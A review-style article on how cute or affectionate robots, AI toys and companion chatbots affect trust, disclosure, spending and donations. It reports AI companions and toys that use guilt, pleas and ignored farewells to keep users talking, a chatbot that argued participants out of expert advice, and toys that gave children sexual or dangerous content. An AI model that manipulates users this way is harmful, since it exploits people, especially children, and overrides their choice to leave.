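Sharing a secret depends more on the listener's motives than on its competence, so a childlike machine should have an advantage in getting people to confide. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which a robot or an adult repeatedly prompted children to reveal a pretend secret. The children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting. The result is worrying for parents who assume that a child would be more guarded with a machine. But the experiment didn't compare the robot with a less cute one, so it can't show what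 the robot's appearance contributed.

Alexander Aroyo and colleagues tested whether a robot could build rapport with adults and then exploit it, as human fraudsters do. Participants played a treasure hunt with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The robot asked them personal questions, offered hints about where to look and later suggested that they gamble their winnings. Players tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the hints and take the gamble.

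The treasure hunt shows that a childlike robot does not make people overly guarded. It can't show that iCub got more information from them than an adult-looking robot or a tablet would have, because every player met the same robot. The questions also came up naturally during a game in a university laboratory, where people may reasonably expect researchers to protect their data.

Alexander Reben, an artist and engineer who studied at MIT, used small cardboard robots to interview strangers for films. The robots have a smiling face and a child's voice, and they ask personal questions. Some people gave remarkably intimate answers, but a film includes the most interesting answers, and people also tell human documentary-makers intimate things. These interviews are a strong reason to run an experiment in which the same robot asks everyone the same questions, but uses an adult's voice for half the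 participants.

People can also reveal things to a machine without talking to it. A camera in a home robot such as Ai Me can record arguments, visitors and what is on the kitchen table. The main objection to making such devices cute is that people can't tell from a harmless face who can see the video. The babyface stereotype makes this objection more plausible, because people may judge the risk by how innocent the robot looks, when the company decides what happens to the recording. But an owner may stop noticing any camera after a few weeks, and only a comparison with a plain device could show that a cute one makes them relax sooner.

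### Warmth without a face

Text chatbots can use affectionate language, praise and emojis in place of visual features such as large eyes. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such wording makes people trust chatbots more, and neither found that it did.

For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. For most of them, the researchers instructed the model to have the chatbot show one of 13 "companionship behaviours", such as validating the user's feelings, claiming to have emotions or calling the user "my darling". The others had no such instruction. The researchers then asked 628 people in the United States, and later 3,646 people in four countries, to read some of the conversations and rate the chatbot.

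In the larger study, companionship behaviours made the chatbot seem less likable and less humanlike. They also lowered trust in its usefulness and what the researchers call affective trust, which includes willingness to share sensitive information with it. The reductions were very small, estimated at between −0.03 and −0.06. Claims of a relationship with the user had some of the clearest negative effects. In the American study, the reductions were larger among women and older people.

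People reading somebody else's conversation may react differently from the person having it. A lonely user might welcome pet names that a reader could find embarrassing. The conversations were also short, so the study can't show what happens after months of use. It does suggest that affectionate wording doesn't easily win the trust of people who have no relationship with the chatbot.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 participants from the United Kingdom decided whether a fictional city should set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, as a group of fictional experts had recommended. They also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then discussed the budget with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

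The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis, while the neutral version did neither. Half of the warm assistants and half of the neutral ones explained their points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on the 100-point scale, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain one. Participants noticed the warmth, but it didn't significantly affect how much they trusted the assistant.

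Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. They also cite research showing that emoticons in formal settings make people seem less competent without making them seem warmer. A babyish voice has a similar drawback in a robot that gives health advice. However, the experiment did not test a childlike persona, and an assistant that writes "Great question" doesn't sound like a child.

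The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on the final decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot had no face, voice or name, and its arguments alone were enough to turn most of these participants against the experts.

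## Does cuteness make people spend or give more?

Cute products can make a lot of money for reasons other than their cuteness. Yim (2021), in *Three Essays on the Impact of Cuteness on Consumer Behavior*, notes that the launch of the mobile game Pokémon GO added $7.5 billion to Nintendo's market value in two days. The game's monsters are cute, but they were also already famous, and hunting for them in real streets was new. To measure the effect of cuteness itself, researchers have to give some people a cute version of a product and others a plain one.

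### Ice cream and staplers

Nenkov and Scott (2014), in *So Cute I Could Eat It Up*, distinguished between two kinds of cuteness. Baby-like cuteness comes from the baby schema and, they argue, makes people think of vulnerability and care. Whimsical cuteness comes from playful touches, such as a face on a kitchen tool, and makes people think of fun and of rewarding themselves. In their experiments, whimsically cute products made people more indulgent, but baby-like cuteness did not.

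*So Cute I Could Eat it Up* (2014), a summary on the blog of the investment firm Alpha Architect, describes an ice-cream taste test with 33 students. Some students used a plain scoop and others a whimsical one of the same size. The newspaper Dawn reported that the whimsical scoop looked like a smiling woman, and that students who used it served themselves about 30% more. In another experiment, 85 students saw either a plain stapler or a cute one. Those who saw the cute one said they would be more likely to use it for things like fun art projects.

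The 30% difference in ice cream comes from only 33 students divided between two scoops, so a few hungry people could account for much of it. The students also didn't pay for the ice cream, so the experiment measured indulgence rather than spending. The scoop was shaped like a grown woman, which makes it a poor stand-in for a robot with a baby's face. Nenkov and Scott's theory predicts that such a robot would not make people indulge themselves unless it also did something playful, such as telling jokes.

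The effect may be fairly easy to weaken. In a follow-up, Scott and Nenkov studied whether reminding consumers of their responsibilities could reduce the indulgence that whimsical products encourage.

### Cookies and vegetable juice

Cute packaging can also put buyers off. In *Too Cute to Be Healthy*, Schnurr (2019) ran three experiments in which people saw a food in either cute or plain packaging and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy it. The cute cookie packet, for example, showed a smiling cartoon cookie, while the plain one showed a picture of a real cookie. In pretests, people found the cute packages more whimsical than the plain ones but no more baby-like.

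| Product | Plain packaging | Cute packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nut snack | 4.71 | 4.43 |
| Chocolate cookies | 4.14 | 4.94 |
| Vegetable juice | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Cereal advertised as tasty | 4.25 | 4.92 |
| Cereal advertised as healthy | 4.55 | 3.92 |

All the differences except the one for nuts were statistically significant. Schnurr's explanation is that cute packaging makes food seem tastier but less healthy. People buy cookies for the taste, so seeming tastier matters more, and they buy vegetable juice for their health, so seeming less healthy matters more. Nuts are somewhere in between, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

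The cereal results are the most useful because only the advertisement changed, while the product and its cute design (a scattering of coloured dots) stayed the same. The dots raised people's interest in the cereal when it was advertised as a treat and lowered it when it was advertised as a health food. A company selling a cute robot might therefore do better by advertising it as fun than as educational, though nobody in these experiments bought anything, and results for cereal may not apply to robots.

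The effect of cute design can also depend on customers' values. Kellogg Insight's *Cashing In on Cute* describes research in which political conservatives were more interested than liberals in a mug with a cute, childlike design. The difference disappeared when the product was a condom.

### Scorpions, gambling and estate agents

Yim proposed that cuteness makes people less careful and so more willing to take risks, unless it makes them think about looking after someone. This matters for sales because trying an unfamiliar product involves a small risk.

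In Yim's first experiment, 86 students opened a box containing an ordinary blue lollipop, a lollipop with a real scorpion inside, and a drawing of a scorpion. The drawing was cute for half the students and not for the others. The scorpion lollipop was chosen by 34.1% of students who saw the cute drawing and 11.9% of those who saw the other drawing. Yim observed a real choice, and some students had to put a scorpion in their mouths. But because the drawing showed the same animal that was in the lollipop, the cute version may have made scorpions less disgusting without making students more adventurous in general.

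Two gambling experiments avoided this problem, and their results were weaker. Participants made 12 choices between a safer and a riskier bet with the same average payoff. Among 169 students, those who saw cute characters on screen chose the riskier bet 6.84 times on average, compared with 6.15 for those who saw no characters. In the other experiment, 232 adults recruited online saw faces of either babies or adults. Those who saw babies chose the riskier bet 5.94 times on average, compared with 5.36 for those who saw adults. Neither difference met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09).

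The effect reversed in the last experiment. Yim had 212 people read a news article about a mass shooting and rate how likely they would be to risk their lives to stop a gunman. The average rating was 4.13 out of 7 when the article appeared beside a cute cartoon character and 3.51 when the character was not cute. It was 2.93 beside a cute advertisement for baby wipes and 3.58 beside a less cute version. Few people can know what they would do in a shooting, but the pattern is consistent with Nenkov and Scott's claim that baby-related cuteness can make people more cautious. If so, a robot that resembles an infant could make its owner hesitate over an expensive upgrade.

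Yim also studied estate agents' profile photographs on the American property website Zillow. Software measured the eyes, nose and mouth in 766 photographs. Each agent's babyface score was six times the relative size of the eyes, minus twice that of the nose, minus that of the mouth. These weights reflect how long people look at each feature rather than how babyish it makes a face, so the score is rather crude. Agents with higher scores had fewer customer reviews, but the score alone explained only about 2% of the variation in review numbers. The link was clear for men but unreliable for women. Review numbers don't directly measure sales, and Yim had no data on how long each agent had been in the business.

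A follow-up experiment with 331 people suggested that the effect depends on the product. They saw a salesman with either a babyish or a mature face and rated how likely they were to write about him or his product online. The babyish face scored higher when he sold a cheap phone plan (5.17 against 4.74 out of 7) and lower when he sold car insurance (4.55 against 4.99). This fits the stereotype that babyfaced people are less competent, since people want competence from someone who sells insurance. However, Yim writes that people rated the babyish face as cuter, while the averages given for the two faces show the opposite, so it is unclear what the experiment compared.

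### How many extra buyers?

Suppose 10 out of every 100 visitors to a company's website buy its plain toy robot, and the company wants to know how many would buy a cute one. It could start from the odds ratio in the lollipop experiment, which was 3.83. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. Among students who saw the cute drawing, 15 chose the scorpion and 29 did not, so the odds were 0.517. Among the others, 5 chose it and 37 did not, so the odds were 0.135. Dividing 0.517 by 0.135 gives 3.83.

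For the plain robot, the odds are 10 ÷ 90 = 0.111. Multiplying by 3.83 gives odds of 0.426 for the cute robot. A proportion equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the cute robot's is 0.426 ÷ 1.426, or about 0.30. The cute design would bring in about 30 buyers per hundred visitors, 20 more than the plain one.

This calculation assumes that visitors to the website respond like the students, that results from a free tasting apply to paid purchases, and that the odds ratio stays the same however popular the product already is. It also treats the odds ratio of 3.83 as exact, but with only 86 students, the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 1.25 to 11.8, and the number of extra buyers varies greatly across that range.

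| Buyers per 100, plain design | Extra buyers if the odds ratio is 1.25 | If it is 3.83 | If it is 11.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 47 |
| 50 | 6 | 29 | 42 |

The low figures are probably the better guide, because small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, and people are usually more careful with their own money than with a free sweet. The word "extra" is also misleading, because every student in the analysis took a lollipop. The cute drawing did not add any customers. It moved people from one lollipop to another, which would help a shop only if the scorpion lollipop were more profitable.

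### Robots that serve customers

Experiments with service robots have mostly measured whether customers want to interact with the robot at all. *The impact of the cuteness of service robots on consumers’ interaction willingness* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, whose participants were mostly young women. In the first two, with 77 and 142 people, participants were more willing to interact with a cuter robot, apparently because they expected to enjoy it. The third, with 170 people, also varied the type of service, and cuteness increased willingness for services people use for pleasure but made no significant difference for practical ones.

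The result resembles Schnurr's, except that cuteness put people off vegetable juice in Schnurr's research but did no clear harm to a practical robot here. However, in a study reported by CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, people trusted friendly-looking robots less than professional-looking ones for practical services (3.88 against 4.64 out of 7), though more for leisure services (4.68 against 3.85). The researchers' explanation is that a competent, adult-like appearance suggests reliability.

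Cuteness may also matter mainly at first. Maeiro, Dias and Pereira (2025), in *Cuteness vs. Usefulness*, surveyed 183 people about robots in hotels, restaurants and other travel businesses. Cuteness was linked to people's initial interest in the robots but not to their acceptance of them, while usefulness and expected performance were linked to both. In a thesis on the same question, Maeiro found that cuteness influenced only people who had never dealt with a service robot.

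One explanation is that guests find a cute robot less charming once a robot has served them. But the survey compared different people rather than following the same guests across visits. Those who had already met a robot may have been more interested in technology from the start, and so less impressed by a cute face. A hotel would have to look at its bookings to find out whether its robot brought guests back.

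Lee's *Customers’ Response to Robots of Different Appearances* reports more encouraging results for hotels. In experiments based on written scenarios, cute robots produced higher satisfaction and a stronger intention to return than "cool" ones did when customers had a communal relationship with the company, meaning one in which people help each other without expecting anything in return. Many firms would like their customers to feel this way. But participants only stated an intention to return to an imaginary hotel, and didn't have to spend any money.

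Wang and Zhou (2026) found in *Cuteness conquest* that people liked cute brands on social media more when the style of cuteness suited the brand's image. Baby-like cuteness suited brands that seemed warm, and whimsical cuteness suited those that seemed competent. The match mattered more to people who felt socially excluded, apparently because a one-sided bond with the brand made up for missing company. This is a reason to worry about cute products aimed at lonely people, although the experiments measured opinions of brands, not spending.

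A cute AI assistant might save a company money even if it sells nothing, because customers may forgive its mistakes. Maeiro and colleagues summarise research by Lv and colleagues, which found that cuteness in AI assistants made people more tolerant of service failures, but only when the failure was minor and they were not in a hurry. A hotel guest might forgive a cute assistant for getting the restaurant's opening hours wrong, but not for failing to book the taxi to the airport. Companies could still benefit, since small failures are far more common than serious ones and each complaint takes up staff time. Whether forgiving customers also ask for fewer refunds is a separate question, which matters because a customer who forgoes a refund out of affection for the assistant loses money.

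### Asking for donations

*Why cuteness converts*, from the German market-research institute NIM, describes a study of virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote things on social media. In campaigns for good causes, cartoon-like characters produced stronger intentions to buy than humanlike ones did. The study suggests that baby-schema features made the cartoon-like characters seem more trustworthy. The effect on buying intentions was small but could still be profitable in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

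In Siegel's *Persuasive Robotics* (2009), an MIT thesis supervised by Breazeal, a humanoid robot with an expressive face spent six weeks asking visitors to Boston's Museum of Science to donate real money. A donation box stood beside the visitors as they talked to the robot. The experiments varied the robot's apparent gender, its distance from the visitor, whether it touched the visitor, and whether visitors could see its operator. Siegel concluded that such factors have a "huge impact" on how people interact with a robot.

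Most visitors gave either nothing or about five dollars, which an average would hide. A feature that raised the average by 50 cents probably would have persuaded one more visitor in ten to give five dollars, rather than getting everyone to give slightly more. The experiments did not vary how cute the robot was. Visitors might have given because the robot was charming, because the museum was a good cause, or because it is awkward to refuse anyone who asks in person.

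Siegel's method is still unusually good for this question because the visitors had to decide on the spot whether to give money. Most participants in the shopping experiments only had to circle a number.

Charm may not be the best way to raise money. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss a charity with one of eight chatbots based on large language models. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in its reasoning. These differences were all in wording, and the combination of traits had no detectable effect on donation decisions.

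People who talked to the pessimistic chatbots felt worse and less connected to the cause, and found the chatbot less trustworthy and competent, yet they tended to donate more. Genç and colleagues had predicted that optimistic chatbots would do better. They suggest that pessimistic language can put people in a bad mood that makes them more compliant, and compare this to a dark pattern.

If that is right, people may give to a chatbot they don't like, perhaps to relieve their own discomfort. But trust, perceived competence and empathy also predicted donations, so the pessimistic chatbots presumably lost some money by seeming untrustworthy and gained more through some other effect. The evidence for that effect is thin, because the chatbots' overall personality made no clear difference to what people decided.

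None of the eight chatbots had a childlike persona. The submissive ones came closest, but adults can be submissive too. A gloomy chatbot also differs from one that claims to be sad, as Miko 3 did when a tester asked about leaving. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers should record how donors feel as well as how much they like the machine. A sad plea from a cute robot could raise more money than a cheerful one but leave donors feeling worse, and a charity that relied on a satisfaction survey might then drop the more effective plea.

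Genç and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots that people perceived as human raised more donations. A childlike persona could make a chatbot seem more or less human. Cartoonish features make a machine look less like a person, but a child's way of talking might make its replies seem more natural, as it did for Eugene Goostman.

### Characters in games and children's apps

Games and children's apps combine a cute character with a shop, so the character can ask for money directly. A cartoon puppy might point at a locked toy and look disappointed when the player closes the payment screen. The puppy's cute appearance and its show of disappointment are separate features, as are the desk robot's appearance and its pleading.

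Stockman and colleagues studied the farming game FarmVille 3 and found that its cute style has many elements and runs through the whole game. They think the game's history and economics show a clear interest in owning and controlling users' data. From this, they argue that cute design threatens people's autonomy, and that regulators should consider that some consumers are vulnerable and that cultures differ in what they find cute.

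Their point about data is a useful correction to studies of spending, because sales figures alone would understate what a company gets from a cute game. Players who never buy anything may still be valuable if the company collects information about them. But the analysis of FarmVille 3 interprets the game's design without using spending records or comparing it with a plainer game. It shows that cuteness and commercial pressure occur together, which could also happen if the designers simply thought that farm animals ought to be cute.

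Counting how many apps use such features would not show whether the features make money. Suppose researchers played 100 children's apps and found a character who looks sad after a refused purchase in 40 of them. They would know that the technique is common and that many children probably encounter it. But it might be common only because designers copy one another, and some of the 40 characters might annoy parents into deleting the app. A technique found in only one app could also be extremely profitable if that app had millions of users.

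A count can still support an ethical objection, since someone can think it is wrong to make a four-year-old feel guilty about a cartoon puppy whether or not the puppy increases sales. But the claim that the puppy costs families money requires evidence that they spend more because of it.

Testing whether a sad puppy increases spending would require an app to show it to some players, a neutral puppy to others and a plain payment screen to the rest, and then compare what their families spend. Researchers would also need to count refunds and deleted apps, because a parent may soon reverse a purchase. They should also record small children's requests to parents, since these children usually can't pay for things themselves and the puppy may first lead them to pester a parent. Game companies could run this comparison more easily than any university because they already have the sales records and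 can show different players different screens.

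## How do cute AI toys and companions keep their users?

Unlike a one-time purchase in a game, a subscription is something a family pays for until somebody cancels it. This gives companies that sell AI toys and companion chatbots a reason to keep users from leaving. Consumer groups and researchers have tested how these products respond to users who want to stop by saying goodbye to them and recording the replies.

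### Saying goodbye to three toys

For PIRG's 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys: Miko 3, the plush rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, and Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test. The testers told each toy in several ways that they needed to leave.

Miko 3 reacted most strongly to goodbyes. Besides the scared face, the line about sadness and the nursery-rhyme video, it answered one goodbye by offering to come along and another with "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to". Grok answered one with a cheerful "Catch you later, space explorer" and another with "Oh, no. Bummer", followed by a suggestion to do something fun together. Kumma said it would be there whenever the tester wanted to talk.

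Kumma, the teddy bear, was the only one of the three toys that never discouraged the testers from leaving. Three toys are too few to show a pattern, but Kumma is evidence that a cuddly toy doesn't have to pressure users to stay. A toy that lets users leave freely is not necessarily safe, since Kumma was also the one that discussed sexual practices at length and explained where to find knives.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same toy can answer the same goodbye differently each time. Murray and colleagues therefore present the replies as a sample. If a toy pleads after one goodbye in ten, someone who says goodbye five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never hearing a plea, so Kumma's good record could be partly luck. Likewise, Miko 3's scared face might be rare, or a child might see it every evening.

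A toy can evidently make an emotional appeal to a person it has no record of. The Miko 3 robot said "You mean a lot to me" in one reply, but when a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot had no answer. Outside a special chat mode, it seemed to retain nothing from one prompt to the next.

The robot also had more familiar ways to bring children back. It gave them a daily bonus of "gems", which they could trade for stickers, and showed them the stickers they had not yet unlocked. After each exchange it displayed four suggestions for what to do next, and the fourth sometimes led to content that required a subscription. Parents could do little to limit the time children spent with the robot. Murray and colleagues paid for the subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, but the limit covered only part of the phone app and the robot kept running.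 In a week when they used the robot for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes.

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. The problems Daily Voice describes involve content and privacy, not how the toys handle goodbyes. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable in longer conversations. Grok and the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and the Ropet took photographs even in Minor Mode. If filters weaken as a conversation goes on, any feature that prolongs it also makes a child more likely to hear something unsuitable.

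### Testers who said "I love you"

Common Sense Media's own researchers tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 through prepared questions and free play, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. When a researcher told Miko 3 that they loved it and looked forward to their chats, it replied that the chats made it "so happy". Asked whether it liked talking to the researcher as much as the researcher liked talking to it, the robot answered "Not as much as I like you". Asked if they could talk all night, it answered "Of course" and moved on to favourite animals.

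The testers invited these answers, and a toy that returns affection is different from one that pleads unprompted. Bondu's repeated messages to a silent tester are better evidence of a design that keeps users, because the tester did nothing to prompt them.

Common Sense Media also rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children. That figure does not measure how often children hear such remarks at home, because the researchers chose some questions to probe for weaknesses. In its survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, but another 33% were unsure. The true rate in homes could be well below 27% and still well above 4%.

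### Thirty free hours

Common Sense Media objects to the business model mainly because a child's attachment to the toy helps sustain the subscription. It reports that some toys marketed as always available limit free use to 30 hours a month. Some also require a credit card for a free trial before anyone can use them, so the company has the family's payment details before the child has had time to become attached.

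A limit of thirty hours a month works out to about an hour a day. A child who talks to the toy for an hour and a half a day will reach it after 20 days, and the parents then have to pay or let the toy go silent for the next ten. The limit affects only the heaviest users, who are probably also the most attached.

A cap also has an innocent purpose. The company pays for the computing behind each minute of conversation, so unlimited free use could ruin it. Because of these costs, once a family pays a flat monthly fee, the company profits most from a child who hardly uses the toy but would be upset to lose it. Such a company would want strong attachment more than long conversations. Bondu's follow-up messages make commercial sense mainly before a family subscribes, when extra minutes bring the family closer to the limit.

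Common Sense Media has no figures on how many families subscribe or why they renew, which only the companies could supply. In its survey, only 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not, while 70% thought it very or extremely important that the toys help children learn. Common Sense Media (2026) also reports in its press release that 79% of parents worried about setting limits on use.

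### What makers and shops did

Curio, which makes Grok, Grem and a soft robot called Gabbo, responded to the criticism by calling its guardrails "meticulously designed" and encouraging parents to monitor conversations, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Keyi, which makes a robotic pet called Loona, did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI, whose models run some of the toys, referred Murray and colleagues to its usage policies, which require other companies to keep minors safe.

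Two makers promised changes. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys in 2025, and when PIRG retested its Kumma bear a year later, the toy cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Alilo announced a "rigorous and detailed review", but its bunny failed the second test too. FoloToy's success suggests that companies can fix explicit content if they try. Filters for explicit content would not catch "Oh, no. Bummer", though, because none of its words are unsuitable for children.

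Some shops acted faster than the makers. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys flagged in the 2026 report. A coalition of more than 155 groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law, and eBay said it continually evaluates its policies.

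### Twelve hundred farewells

The toy tests give examples of pleading but not its frequency, which De Freitas and colleagues measured in companion chatbots. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since they can more easily just close the app. Across three collections of real conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

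The team then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team repeated this 200 times for each app, and two members judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
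| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues report that an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, excluding Flourish. With Flourish included, the figure is about 31%, or 374 of 1,200 replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

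Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, and the researchers had predicted that it would not manipulate people. But commercial pressure can't fully explain the manipulation, because Chai carried advertisements and sold extras, yet produced fewer than a quarter as many manipulative replies as PolyBuzz. Some platforms also let users create characters. A clingy goodbye may come from a user's description or from romantic fiction in the model's training data, even if no one at the company asked for it, though the company could still have noticed and stopped it.

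De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a text chatbot. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 s | 0.23 |
| A plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 s | 0.93 |
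| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 s | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 1.59 |
| A promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 s | 3.60 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. Only the number of messages rose by roughly the 14 times given in the paper's abstract. The time rose about sixfold at most, to an average of under two minutes.

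People spent much of that time trying to leave. The team read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Around 43% of people answered politely. After Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Questionnaires suggested that people stayed for "one more thing" out of curiosity, and that anger was one reason they sent more messages after the manipulative replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the results.

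Of these lines, the plea is the most similar to Miko 3's, and it was the least effective, adding only 26 seconds. In a later experiment, needy and coercive lines also did the most to make people feel manipulated and want to quit. Pleading with adults therefore seems not worth the risk for a company. A toy company may face less of that risk, because the child hears the plea but a parent decides whether to cancel. Parents might never find out about Miko 3's pleas, since its app gives them summaries of activity rather than transcripts. Guilt may also grow over a relationship of several months, which a 15-minute chat can't show.

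Jessie had no face or voice, and most characters in the apps are friends or romantic partners rather than children. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the emotional appeal and doesn't test cuteness. Combining it with Horstmann's experiment on Nao wouldn't complete the table of desk robots, because this experiment measured how many seconds people stayed in a chat, while Horstmann's measured whether people switched off a robot.

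### Children with Gabbo, Grem and Grok

Adults did the testing for both PIRG and Common Sense Media, but other researchers have watched children use the toys. Their studies suggest that current toys have trouble keeping up a conversation, let alone keeping a child's interest. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project that included the first structured observations of young children with a toy of this kind. The team watched children play with Gabbo and ran an online survey and focus groups with early-years educators, according to Christ's College, Cambridge.

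The children, aged three to five, often struggled to talk with Gabbo. UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation* reports that the toy did not register interruptions and could not tell a child's voice from an adult's. Gabbo also got in the way of pretend play and play with other people (Dezeen, 2026), though the researchers thought such toys could support language development (CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) gives both findings).

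When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", its reply began, according to DESIblitz, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The researchers worried that such answers could teach children that their feelings do not matter. Unlike Miko 3's plea, the reply displays no need, but it also pushes the child to continue. Asking what was wrong might have been a better way to keep the child engaged.

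Older children lost patience with the toys in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions. The children were charmed at first. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three of them squealed and one hugged it. But the toys shut down only in response to the phrase "go to sleep". When a boy tried "Go to bed" and then asked for "like two seconds" of sleep, the toy kept offering him things to do. He complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

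Other children shouted, shook the toys and banged one on the head. Two boys told theirs it was under arrest. When that failed, they stopped trying to interrupt and asked it for jokes, which briefly amused them. The toys' persistence is more likely the result of poor engineering than a deliberate tactic, since answering a request for quiet with another suggestion also irritates customers. But it resembles the tactic of ignoring a farewell that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and the effect on a child who cannot end a conversation is much the same.

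When Gabbo kept referring them to Curio's phone app, two of the children recognised this as "advertising" without help. By the end, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), children were calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joking about throwing them in the ocean.

Dangol warned in the same article that such toys might manipulate children into attachment. Her team didn't observe this, and its findings suggest that a soft body and a friendly voice cannot make up for a toy's failure to pick up what children say. But the children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, and they had friends and adults around them. A lonely child with a toy in bed might tolerate such failures far more, and better speech recognition would remove much of the frustration. Jason Yip, one of Dangol's co-authors, says nobody yet knows how long children will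 want to play with these toys.

Children seem to like the idea of a friendly talking toy. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged seven to nine bring a favourite toy to school and design an AI version of it. Over two weeks, the children chose its purpose, personality, voice and rules, then talked to it. Most gave their toys kind personalities and supportive roles. When a toy didn't behave as they had intended, they usually corrected it or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. Their choices make it harder to argue that companies impose friendly personas on children who don't want them, but it doesn't follow that children would choose a toy that objects when they leave.

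### Do children think the toy is alive?

A plea should work better on a child who believes that a living thing is making it. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children of five and under, partly because, it argues, children that young cannot reliably tell AI from real people. In OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay warns of "false trust and friendship".

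Some of the children's behaviour in Dangol's study fits this concern. They asked the toys about their birthdays and favourite colours, said "please", and tried to tickle the toys' toes. One girl was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. Dangol and colleagues also cite earlier research in which children attributed emotions and intentions to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

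However, the same children gave the toys hard sums and celebrated when one failed. A girl who had introduced herself to Grem later said, "Yeah, this thing does not work." Another child found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Children have long asked teddy bears questions and told them "I love you", often while knowing that the bear is a toy, so their behaviour during play is weak evidence of what they believe.

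"Alive" also covers several beliefs, and a child can hold one without the others. A child might think that a toy has feelings but doesn't grow, or that it can think but can't be hurt. Most of the children who met Robovie thought it had feelings but accepted that people could buy and sell it. For Miko 3's plea to cause guilt, a child only has to believe that the robot will be sad, and a child who knows it runs on a battery could still believe that.

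The toy's form may influence these beliefs. Xiao and colleagues mention research by Xu and colleagues in which speech and a physical body affected how children perceived an AI partner. To learn whether cuteness also matters, researchers could give children either a plain or a babyish robot, have it respond when they say goodbye, and ask them whether it is sad that they are leaving. They would also need to record whether the children stay, because people's actions don't always match their beliefs. Many of Jessie's users were adults who knew they were talking to a chatbot and still tried to let it down gently.

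## Does Paro show that a cute robot can do good?

Some care homes give people with dementia a cute robot, hoping to calm them or cheer them up. Researchers have studied Paro, a furry robot that looks like a baby harp seal, more than any other robot pet. Like many AI toys, Paro has big eyes and a soft body and responds to affection. But it makes seal noises instead of talking, and a nurse usually decides when someone holds it.

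### An animal few people know

Takanori Shibata, a Japanese roboticist, began developing personal robots in 1993. Shibata wanted to offer something like a pet to people who could not keep one because of allergies, bites, infections or the time animals need. Many care-home residents cannot keep pets either. Most homes in Australia do not allow it, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*.

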